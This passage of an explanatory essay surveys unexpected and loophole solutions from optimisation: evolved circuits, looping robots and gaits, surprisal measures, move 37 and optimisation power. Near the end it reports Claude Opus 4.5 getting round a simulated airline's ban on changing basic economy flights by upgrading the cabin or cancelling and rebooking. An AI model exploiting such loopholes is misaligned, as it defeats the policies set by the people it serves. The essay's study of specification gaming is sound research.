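Work from 2026 reports similar exploits, most of which involve nothing extreme. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for a formula to measure progress as a procedure called a blow-up gradually simplifies a badly behaved geometric shape. Some early formulas were exploits that used the number of new components the procedure had created so far. That number can show that the procedure has taken another step, but not whether the shape has improved.

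*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) concerns the largest object that can pass through a winding three-dimensional corridor. Its search inflated the score in three ways: by exploiting an out-of-date part of the calculation, by stretching the spacing between the control points of the movement, and by exploiting the finite grid used for measurement. Recalculating the out-of-date part at least every 25 iterations cut that error by three orders of magnitude, to an average of 0.000025. The paper warns that a search that optimises and picks its winner on the same grid cannot detect that it has exploited the grid.

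A poor objective can also produce a dull result. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) used language models to design programs for 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which a solver must make a long list of logical conditions true at once. They measured progress by the largest puzzle size at which a solver succeeded more than half the time, which was 453 variables for the starting solver. One run scored solvers only on how many 320-variable puzzles they solved, though the starting solver could already handle that size. After 62 new designs, the run had not improved on 453 variables. With a better objective, written by an expert, one run reached 2,560 variables and another stopped at 640.

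## Why does search find what designers never considered?

The twitching swimmers and vibrating robots depended on faults in a simulator, but many surprising solutions don't. They arise because designers rule out most of the search space without saying so, while the optimiser is constrained only by what they wrote down. An optical engineer would never consider a lens 20 metres thick, so nobody thinks to forbid one. Lehman and colleagues note that fitness functions often omit experts' implicit knowledge because the solutions it excludes seem too ridiculous to need a penalty.

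Suppose the solutions a designer has in mind make up a share p of the search space, and other solutions that satisfy the objective equally well make up a share q. If a search tried candidates at random until one worked, the chance that it would stop at an unexpected solution is

q / (p + q).

If a search chose at random among solutions, and nine were unexpected for every expected one, it would surprise the designer 90 percent of the time, even if none of the nine were extreme in value or effect. Evolution and training don't try candidates at random, so the chance of a surprise also depends on how easily a series of small improvements leads to each solution.

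Search may surprise designers because they left a constraint unstated, because they wrongly believed something was impossible, or because a loophole in the score is easier to exploit than the goal is to achieve. These causes can overlap, but they reflect different mistakes, and some of the resulting solutions are good.

### A circuit with no clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s in which Adrian Thompson deliberately left out the usual constraints. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz electrical tone (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other.

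Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time each cycle of the input. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each element of the chip responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a user can turn into a different circuit by loading new settings. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours in a simple logical operation and pass the result on. Each cell's settings took 18 bits, so the corner took 1,800 bits and had 2^1800 possible configurations, or about 10^542. None of them could damage the chip, so Thompson did not have to exclude any.

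The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip and fed the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. The score was proportional to

|k₁V₁ − k₂V₁₀|,

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the total output voltages during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants that correct a bias in the measurements. A large difference in either direction earned a high score. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring of the higher scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

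Each test took about five seconds, and the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Its roughly 250,000 tests covered a negligible fraction of the possible configurations.

The best of the original 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was basically copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, but the waveforms were very odd. Thompson writes that those at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the circuit had swapped its outputs for the two tones, which did not affect the score. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100.

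Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random and fixed their outputs at a constant value. If performance suffered, it released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another. Some effects were so small that Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to spot them. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells.

A few of these cells had no wired path to the output. Holding some of them at a constant value caused stray pulses or a short delay. One had an output connected to nothing, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held that cell constant. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

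### Why an engineer would not have drawn it

To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the electrical interactions among all the pieces of metal, oxide and silicon, and would have to consider all of them at every stage. Thompson says this is impractical, so human designers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and then use the finished parts as building blocks for something larger.

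Digital logic is a product of this approach. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Engineers call these states 1 and 0, and they follow design rules, such as using a clock to coordinate the parts, that keep this description accurate. If a circuit breaks those rules, the transistors still work, but the description may no longer be accurate.

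The genetic algorithm did not need the simplification because it could improve a circuit without a model of how it worked. Thompson did not require a clock or separate modules, or restrict feedback loops, so the algorithm could use any behaviour of the transistors that improved the score.

The result was extreme by a digital designer's expectations, although the transistors were on a commercial type of chip and responded to ordinary voltages in ordinary ways. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have, though he admits that a genius might prove this wrong. Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit's success was hoped for, and that the surprise came when Thompson examined how it worked.

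Conventional rules also help a circuit work on any chip of the same type and across a wide range of temperatures, a benefit the score did not measure. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. Thompson later warmed it to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the two tones occasionally flickered to the wrong voltage.

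Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's measurements suggest it was less fragile than this sounds. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved and made occasional errors outside it. At its normal temperature, it also tolerated variation in the tones, giving one steady answer for every tone Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and the other for every tone below 1.6 kHz.

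Thompson planned to make the circuits more reliable by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. That would have made reliability part of the objective without bringing back the digital design rules. Engineers who follow those rules normally get some reliability without specifying it, but a search that drops the rules has to test for it.

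### The robots that drove in loops

Unexpected solutions can also outnumber expected ones in a very small search space. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes the light-seeking robots, some of which reversed towards the lamp. Eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, drove around a pen measuring 130 by 200 centimetres, with the lamp in the middle. Whenever a robot reached the lamp, a built-in routine sent it to a random spot at the edge.

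Each controller consisted of four whole numbers, a, b, c and d, between −8 and 7. The robot compared its two light sensors and set s to 1 if the left one was brighter, or to 0 otherwise. It then set its wheel speeds as follows:

left wheel = a + b × s

right wheel = c + d × s

This gives 16^4 = 65,536 possible controllers. Since s is always 0 or 1, each controller has just two movements, one for when the left side is brighter and one for when it isn't.

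The textbook solution comes from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. The robot curves towards whichever side the light is on, so it weaves its way to the lamp. Watson and colleagues tuned a controller of this kind by hand and intended its performance to be an upper bound.

The robots evolved without a central computer. Reaching the lamp raised a robot's "energy", a number that tracked its recent success. Robots with more energy broadcast their controller settings more often, one at a time, sometimes randomly raising or lowering the value by 1. A robot within range was more likely to replace its own setting with the one it received if its own energy was low.

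In many runs, the robots settled on driving in loops, always turning in the same direction but in wider or tighter curves depending on the sensors. Over six runs of 140 minutes each, the evolved robots on average eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-tuned ones, despite taking a less direct route. The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, since Watson and colleagues put the probability that the evolved robots were better at 0.935.

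Speed may explain the result. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a swaggering robot that drove too fast could travel far in the wrong direction before its next reading. Occasionally it missed the lamp. Watson and colleagues had to run the hand-tuned design below the motors' top speed, but they saw looping robots drive faster.

Another reason, according to Lehman and colleagues, is that spinning takes up an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and takes up a relatively tiny part. They add that spinning coped better with differences between the robots and was less likely to get stuck in corners. In the 2002 paper, these are mostly hypotheses for future investigation. Watson co-authored both papers, so the later one may draw on further analysis.

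Counting the controllers supports part of the explanation. A robot turns left when its right wheel moves faster than its left. If the wheels follow the equations exactly, 6,580 of the 65,536 controllers (10 percent) turn the robot left when the left side is brighter and right otherwise, as the textbook solution requires. Another 45,800 (70 percent) turn it the same way whatever the sensors read, as looping requires.

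One-way turners are seven times as common as controllers of the other kind, so a search not guided by the textbook is much more likely to start with one. The count does not show how many good controllers of each kind there are, because many in both groups are useless. Some spin on the spot, and some one-way turners ignore the sensors.

Having many similar neighbours may also help a solution survive. The robots kept overwriting single numbers in each other's controllers, so a behaviour that depended on a precise combination of all four numbers could easily be lost. Watson and colleagues suggest that looping may have been more robust to such changes. If so, the search favoured looping for its robustness as well as for how often it reached the lamp.

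### Things that were supposed to be impossible

Watson and colleagues set their upper bound too low. Other researchers have been wrong about whether a task was possible at all.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage in less than two minutes. Before any damage occurred, they used a simulation to build a library of gaits, or ways to walk. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined how its joints moved. They sorted the gaits by the proportion of time each leg touched the ground, using five levels from 0 to 1 for each leg, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. They searched for the fastest gait for each combination and found about 13,000 gaits. A damaged robot could then try promising gaits from the library until it found one that worked.

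One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time. Lehman and colleagues say the team thought this was impossible, but the search found a solution in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot started on its feet, but this didn't count because the measurements ignored the first few tenths of a second.

The team had assumed that a robot with no feet on the ground could not push against anything. The instructions did not require the robot to stay upright, so walking on its elbows was a valid entry in a library of varied gaits. The gait was extreme in value because foot contact was at its minimum, but the search found it only because the team had included the case of no foot contact.

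In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. Lehman and colleagues explain that a bug in the new version had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks still got it there by repeatedly turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

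The difference in speed was probably essential. If the base could turn freely, swinging the elbow out would rotate it one way and swinging the elbow back would cancel the rotation. With some friction, the slow swing would be too weak to move the base, while the fast swing would turn it a little. The bug made the task harder and the solution slower, but the solution did not depend on unrealistic physics. A real arm with a broken motor and the right amount of friction could presumably do the same.

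Ecarlat and colleagues used a search to find as many ways as possible for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they deliberately stopped the gripper from opening and closing, which they expected would limit the arm to clumsy pushing. The search found ways for the arm to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and ended up held between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of places.

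Designers are sometimes wrong about how small a solution can be. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a standard problem, in which a program must choose which input signal to forward. The evolved program seemed to have too few rules to do this correctly, so Hodjat's team suspected a scoring error and tested the program on every possible input. It got every answer right. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Thompson's circuit had similarly used physical effects that don't appear on a wiring diagram.

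### When the loophole is nearer than the goal

Elbow-walking was a valid answer once the team understood it, whereas a loophole is a solution that experimenters understand and still don't want. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a flaw in a measure is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended outcome.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The answers changed at random every generation, so the networks could not inherit them. To the team's surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

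Food and poison always appeared alternately, so the networks only had to switch between eating and not eating. This takes one bit of memory and no recognition, whereas learning which of ten kinds of object are edible requires a network to recognise all ten and use at least ten bits of memory. The team fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

Thompson also had to close a loophole before the circuit could evolve. A circuit that connects its input straight to its output can't tell tones apart, but it would have earned a slightly positive score because of small differences in how the equipment measured the two tones. The search could easily find this connection and then get stuck there, since the small changes available did not lead to anything better. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a direct connection scored zero.

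The score also had to reward partial progress. In earlier experiments, Thompson checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 1 from a 0, and the search failed. Measuring the average voltage worked because it rewarded very small improvements. A circuit that could tell the tones apart would presumably have scored well under either method, but the simpler check gave the search no gradual route to one. The same limit applies to solutions that would be extreme in value or effect.

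## Extreme by whose expectations, and can the distance be measured?

The most common kind of solution in a search space can be the last one its designer would think of. Information theory offers a way to measure how far such a solution is from expectations, but the result depends heavily on whose expectations go into the calculation.

### Surprisal and move 37

The *surprisal* of an outcome with probability p is

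S = −log₂(p),

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, three heads in a row have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. As *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* explains, the probability comes from some model of what could happen. For solutions to a task, that model is the *reference distribution*, which gives a probability to each solution that could have turned up.

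Move 37 is one of the few famous surprises with a published probability. AlphaGo played it in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Google DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of the move "being used" at 1 in 10,000, without specifying by whom. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, describes the figure in a piece for Google Arts & Culture as AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. The estimate presumably came from the part of the program that had learned to predict human moves from thousands of expert games.

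On that figure, the surprisal is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. This is slightly more than the surprisal of 13 heads in a row.

The move has a very different probability under other reference distributions. The board has 361 points and held at most 36 stones, so a player who picked an empty point at random would have chosen this one about once in 325 tries. AlphaGo's own final choices form another distribution. After looking ahead, the program chose this move over the ones a human would probably have played.

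| Reference distribution | Probability of move 37 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, as AlphaGo estimated | 1/10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Random choice of an empty point | about 1/325 | 8.3 bits |
| AlphaGo itself, if it would repeat the move nine times in ten (invented) | 9/10 | 0.2 bits |

If these figures are right, a random player was about 30 times as likely as an expert to play the move. Experts avoid most of the board on most turns, so this is less odd than it sounds.

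Surprisal also doesn't measure quality. Two games later, Lee played move 78, which helped him win. Google DeepMind gives it the same chance of 1 in 10,000. A terrible blunder could have the same surprisal as either move. Both moves put one ordinary stone on an empty point, so neither was extreme in value or effect.

The 13.3-bit figure depends on the accuracy of the model of human play. *KataGo v1.15.x* discusses a newer model of this kind and questions how far it should be trusted on moves to which it gives extremely low probabilities. Each tenfold error in the probability changes the surprisal by 3.3 bits. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the surprisal was 10.0 bits, and if it was 1 in 100,000, 16.6 bits.

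### Choosing a reference distribution

Changing the reference distribution can even change which of two solutions is stranger. The probabilities in this table are invented. "Random genomes" means controllers with randomly chosen settings, and "designers' guesses" means the probabilities the designers would have given before the run.

| | Under random genomes | Under designers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
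| Controller A | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/1,000 (10.0 bits) |
| Controller B | 1/1,000 (10.0 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

Controller A surprises the designers more, even though controller B is rarer among random genomes. The light-seeking robots are a milder example, since their looping was common among random controllers but absent from the textbook.

Random search has the advantage that anyone can calculate its probabilities or estimate them by sampling, and they give a rough idea of what a search will find first. But the probabilities depend on how the programmer encoded the solutions. Suppose a robot's controller contains a whole number from 1 to 10, and the robot turns right only if the number is 10. If the number is chosen at random, the robot turns right one time in ten, for a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If another programmer stores the direction as a single binary digit, the chance is one in two and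 the surprisal is 1 bit, although the resulting behavior is the same.

Random search is also of little use for measuring how surprising a single solution is. Thompson's circuit had 1,800 binary settings, so under random choice every configuration has the same surprisal of 1,800 bits, whether or not it works. The measure becomes useful only after someone groups solutions into kinds, such as "loops" and "steers", and that grouping is another human choice.

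Human practice is a better guide to what will startle an expert, and Go has enough game records to estimate it. KataGo's model of human play, which KataGo's *Extra Networks* dates to July 2024, learned from many games between people of different ranks and periods. It can predict how a beginner would play, or how a professional would have played in any year back to 1800. Human practice is therefore a family of distributions that vary by rank and period. Most engineering problems have too few recorded attempts for anyone to train a similar model.

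The best way to judge whether a solution is extreme relative to its designers' expectations is to compare it with their own guesses. But designers seldom write their guesses down, and a list of guesses omits whatever nobody imagined. An omitted solution has a probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal, which is useless for comparing cases. Designers can avoid this by reserving some probability for "something else". If they reserve 10 percent, any unforeseen kind of solution has a surprisal of at least 3.3 bits.

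A trained model's own earlier behaviour is another possible baseline. Developers could record what the model did on many tasks before an update, then check whether the updated model does anything that used to be rare. The number of recordings limits how rare a behaviour they can measure. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that its probability was below 3 in 1,000, and so that its surprisal was above 8.4 bits, but they can't tell whether it was 9 bits or 20. This baseline also treats anything the old model did often as ordinary, including cheating on tests.

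No single distribution is right for every purpose. Designers also have to choose a distribution before they can use a safeguard, such as the quantiliser, that depends on staying close to ordinary behaviour.

### Surprise as a change of mind

An improbable event can leave people's beliefs exactly where they were. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, therefore define surprise by how far an observation moves an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M and, after seeing the data D, updates it to P(M|D) by Bayes' theorem. The Bayesian surprise is

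Σ P(M|D) × log₂[P(M|D) / P(M)],

summed over all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a hypothesis.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that a simulator has a fault. The fault would make half of all runs produce a creature that shoots into the air, which would never happen otherwise. The engineer then sees such a creature. The chance of this was 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, so the surprisal is 4 bits. The probability of a fault rises from 1/8 to 1, so the Bayesian surprise is log₂(8) = 3 wows.

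Suppose instead that the creature wobbles in a pattern that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 whether or not the simulator has a fault. The surprisal is 13.3 bits, as for move 37, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the wobble gives the engineer no evidence for or against a fault.

Television static is the usual example of how high surprisal can fail to hold attention. Any particular pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so each new frame has a high surprisal, yet viewers soon lose interest. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox. Once viewers have concluded that the screen shows static, more static doesn't change that conclusion.

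Itti and Baldi tested the idea by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips. A computer model rated how surprising each part of the picture was, using simple features such as colour and movement. About 72 percent of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise, rising to 84 percent for shifts in which all four people who saw a clip looked at the same place. This is decent evidence about what catches the eye, but an engineer's surprise at a robot involves much more than colour and movement. *Novelty or Surprise?* also doubts that this is the only Bayesian account of surprise, or the best one.

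The definition accounts for how move 37 changed Lee's view of AlphaGo, which the move's probability does not. In a remark quoted by Google DeepMind, Lee says he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw the move. If a beginner had played an equally improbable move, Lee would probably have taken it for a mistake and learned nothing new about beginners.

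Bayesian surprise has its own limitation, because observers can only update hypotheses they have already considered. An engineer who never considered a fault in the simulator has no probability for that hypothesis to update, and may attribute the flying creature's success to unusually effective legs.

### The test of emergence

Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that imitate living things, tried to give surprise a formal role. They often called a behaviour "emergent" when simple parts produced something striking together, and critics complained that the label had become too easy to award. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), proposed a test with three conditions:

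- Design: the designer has described the local interactions between the system's parts in one language, L₁.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language, L₂.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passes their test because the rules cover only single cells and turns, and nothing about them suggests a highway.

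A robot that follows walls fails the test. Its designer gave it one behaviour that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles, and Ronald and colleagues think anyone who knows this could readily work out that it would follow walls.

Simulated flocks of birds passed the test when they first appeared in 1987. Each bird kept its distance from its neighbours, matched their direction and moved towards their average position, and the flock parted smoothly around obstacles. By 1999 the birds' rules had not changed, but the technique was so common in computer graphics that, according to Ronald and colleagues, one could argue that the flocks no longer passed.

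In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner object to defining emergence by surprise, arguing that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. Their example is the glider, a pattern that moves across the grid in the Game of Life, a simple program in which cells switch on and off. If emergence required surprise, the glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and not even then if a friend had already described it. They prefer to ask whether describing the whole system takes different concepts from describing its parts.

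The objection is a good one if emergence is supposed to be a fact about the system. It is weaker against "extreme relative to expectations", which explicitly compares a solution with what some people expected.

Ronald and Sipper (2001) refine this by asking how quickly the surprise fades. People are easily surprised, so the test is how hard it is to connect the design with the behaviour. By that standard, the creatures that fell over are a weak case, since one sentence about speed and height explains the result. Thompson's circuit is a much stronger case, because even a reader who knows how evolution built it may struggle to see why cells with no wired path to the output should matter.

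### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky uses a similar logarithm for a different purpose. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the aim is to measure how strongly a process has pushed the world towards its goals. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes by preference, along with a baseline that gives their probabilities without any optimisation. The optimisation power behind an outcome x is then

−log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

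If eight equally likely outcomes are ranked from best to worst, each has a surprisal of 3 bits. But reaching the best outcome counts as 3 bits of optimisation power, while reaching the second best counts as 2, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. Reaching the worst counts as 0.

In practice, too, optimisation power doesn't measure how surprising a solution is. Dawkins's program bred one line of Shakespeare from about 10^40 possible strings, which amounts to roughly 133 bits of optimisation power against a baseline of random typing. But Dawkins had set that line as the target, so its appearance was hardly surprising. Two robots that reach the lamp equally often also have equal optimisation power, even if one steers as the textbook recommends and the other does something bizarre.

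The result also depends on whose preferences set the ranking. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored more points than the average human player. But it gets zero bits if boats are ranked by finishing time, with those that never finish tied for last place. A large gap between the two rankings is a sign of specification gaming, and it can exist whether or not anyone was surprised.

Yudkowsky notes that people tend to judge how impressive a solution is against a human baseline. They give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find the same problem very hard. This may be why pausing a game can seem more remarkable than completing a level, although a program that presses random buttons would pause far more often than it would complete a level.

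The baseline is a problem here too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to improve the measure, all of which assume a default distribution for what would happen without the optimiser. A commenter on the essay says that finding the right default is "the entire problem", and imagines one button that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation power than pressing the second, though both take the same effort.

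### How expectations changed in Go

Go also offers unusually good evidence of how expectations change after a surprise. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from the programs.

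The quality score compares each human move with the move that KataGo, a Go program, rates best in the same position. KataGo estimates the chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move 52 percent, the player scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. This score tends to fall over time because each new game adds to the known sequences.

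Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available in 2017. Novelty jumped at about the same time, against its usual downward trend. The two changes were connected:

| | Change in quality after the programs appeared | Compared with familiar moves before | Compared with familiar moves after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | up 0.60 points | – | – |
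| Novel moves | up 1.11 points | 0.61 points worse | 0.09 points worse |

These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between players and between stages of the game. Leaving known sequences used to put players at a noticeable disadvantage, but afterwards that disadvantage almost disappeared.

Shin and colleagues checked whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games had left every known sequence by move 21. When they counted 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself as if they had been played before 2016, the rise in novelty hardly changed. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the study compares one period with another, without a group of professionals who had never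 encountered the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

The model of human play learned the same shift. KataGo's developer describes a very sharp change across 2017 and 2018 in the model's predictions of how professionals play the 3-3 invasion, a move deep into an opponent's corner. Move 37 itself is no longer so unusual for strong programs. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. If professionals now chose such a move once in 100 games (an invented figure) instead of once in 10,000, its surprisal would have halved to 6.6 bits, even though the move and the board position were the same.

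### Why old surprises look obvious

Readers who think they would have predicted a trick may be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. This happens partly because an explanation draws attention to the causes it names. After reading that a simulator recorded an enormous force as zero, an engineer can't easily go back to seeing the force as one of many seemingly harmless details.

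Hindsight changes the reference distribution used to calculate surprisal. Suppose an engineer would have given the overflow a 1 in 1,000 chance before the run, but now sincerely remembers thinking it was about 1 in 4. The surprisal appears to be 2 bits when it was about 10. These probabilities are invented, but hindsight usually makes outcomes seem less surprising than they were.

People can learn from surprising results. The Go professionals changed how they played, and a programmer who has read about GenProg's empty list may anticipate the next such solution. Hindsight bias is the separate mistake of projecting today's knowledge onto the people who ran the original experiment, which makes the result seem less surprising than it was. Retelling can exaggerate the surprise, since an anecdote is better if everyone was astonished. Without a record from the time, a reader has no good way to correct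 for either distortion.

### Predictions before the run

Ronald and colleagues suggest that anyone who defines emergence as a departure from the observer's model should document their expectations first. The same applies to surprising solutions. Before a run, the designers would list the kinds of solution they can imagine, add "something else", and give each a probability, with the total equal to 1. They would also need a written rule for deciding which kind a result belongs to, and preferably a judge who hasn't seen the predictions. Otherwise, a judge could count a robot that drives backwards as "drives to the light" or as "something else", depending on which prediction they wanted to confirm.

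Every run has to count, including the dull ones. Suppose a team gives a 90 percent chance to the expected kinds of solution, taken together, and 10 percent to anything else. If those probabilities are accurate, the average surprisal over many runs will be

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

If 30 of 100 runs end in something else, the average is about 1.10 bits. The excess shows that the team was overconfident. A single startling result would not be enough evidence of this, because outcomes with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often.

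Several groups could predict the outcomes of the same runs. Newcomers and veterans would probably give different probabilities, and a random sample of candidates from the search space would provide a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. The designers could also record the ranges they expect for measurable quantities, such as thickness or force, and the files or machines they expect the program to access. A result could then fall outside the predicted kinds of solution while staying within every predicted range, or the reverse.

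## Is an unexpected solution more likely to be a harmful one?

A team that writes down its predictions can tell afterwards which results surprised it, but it has to judge separately whether those results did any harm. People usually ask how many surprising solutions were harmful, and seldom ask how many of the harmful ones were expected.

The two answers can be very different. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 solutions that its software produced, with these invented results:

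| | Good | Bad | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 30 | 20 | 40 percent |
| Expected | 855 | 95 | 10 percent |

An unexpected solution is four times as likely to be bad as an expected one. Yet 95 of the 115 bad solutions, or 83 percent, are of a kind the company expected, so inspecting only the unexpected solutions would miss most of the bad ones.

Nobody seems to have collected the figures needed to answer this question, so the evidence comes from individual cases and studies of particular failures. Here, a good solution does what the people relying on it need without hurting anyone else. Bad solutions range from a broken program that passes its tests to an algorithm that denies sick people care.

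### Surprises that turned out well

One well-documented welcome surprise is a digital organism that counted its steps. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes 50 populations of up to 3,600 self-copying programs each. Every program had its own grid with a trail of food. It could sense only whether the cell it occupied held food, a signal to turn or nothing, so it could find the end of the trail only by stepping past it.

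Food made a program run faster and therefore reproduce sooner. A program that visited u different cells of the trail and took e steps off it earned a bonus proportional to

2^(u − e).

One step off the trail halved the bonus. The team thought no program could do better than to follow the trail and take one step too many, and other populations evolved to do that.

One population evolved a program that did better on trails that turned right. It counted its steps, turned round at a set distance and went back along the trail without ever touching an empty cell. On trails that turned left, it took the expected extra step. Grabowski and colleagues had not selected for counting and call its appearance a complete surprise.

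They then tried the program on new trails. When they lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the program turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turning trail, it went the wrong way at the first corner and never reproduced. The program had evolved on only four trails, and its solution worked well on those. Expected solutions can be fragile in the same way, since they can also fit their training conditions too closely.

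Babak Hodjat's suspiciously small signal-forwarding program passed a much more thorough test, which covered every possible input. The program imitated a multiplexer, a device that uses a few control signals to choose which of several data signals to pass on. With 3 control signals and 8 data signals, for example, there are 2^11 = 2,048 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. The team expected the test of its own version to expose a bug but found no errors, so the program's size was no longer a reason to doubt its answers.

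Mathematical proofs allow a similar check. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. They could check the argument step by step, whether or not anyone had foreseen it.

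Some welcome surprises are more ordinary. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. Bentley then evolved several tables, and Lehman and colleagues report that one has been in use for nearly two decades.

### A route the airline had not closed

Whether a surprise is good can depend on whose interests count. The software company Sierra runs a benchmark called τ²-bench, in which AI models do simulated customer service jobs. In one part, the model works for an airline that does not allow changes to basic economy flights. The benchmark counts refusing to make such a change as the right answer.

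Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) found a way to change flights for basic economy passengers, although the airline's policy allowed flight changes only in other cabins. The policy let any passenger change cabin, so the model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. In other cases, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

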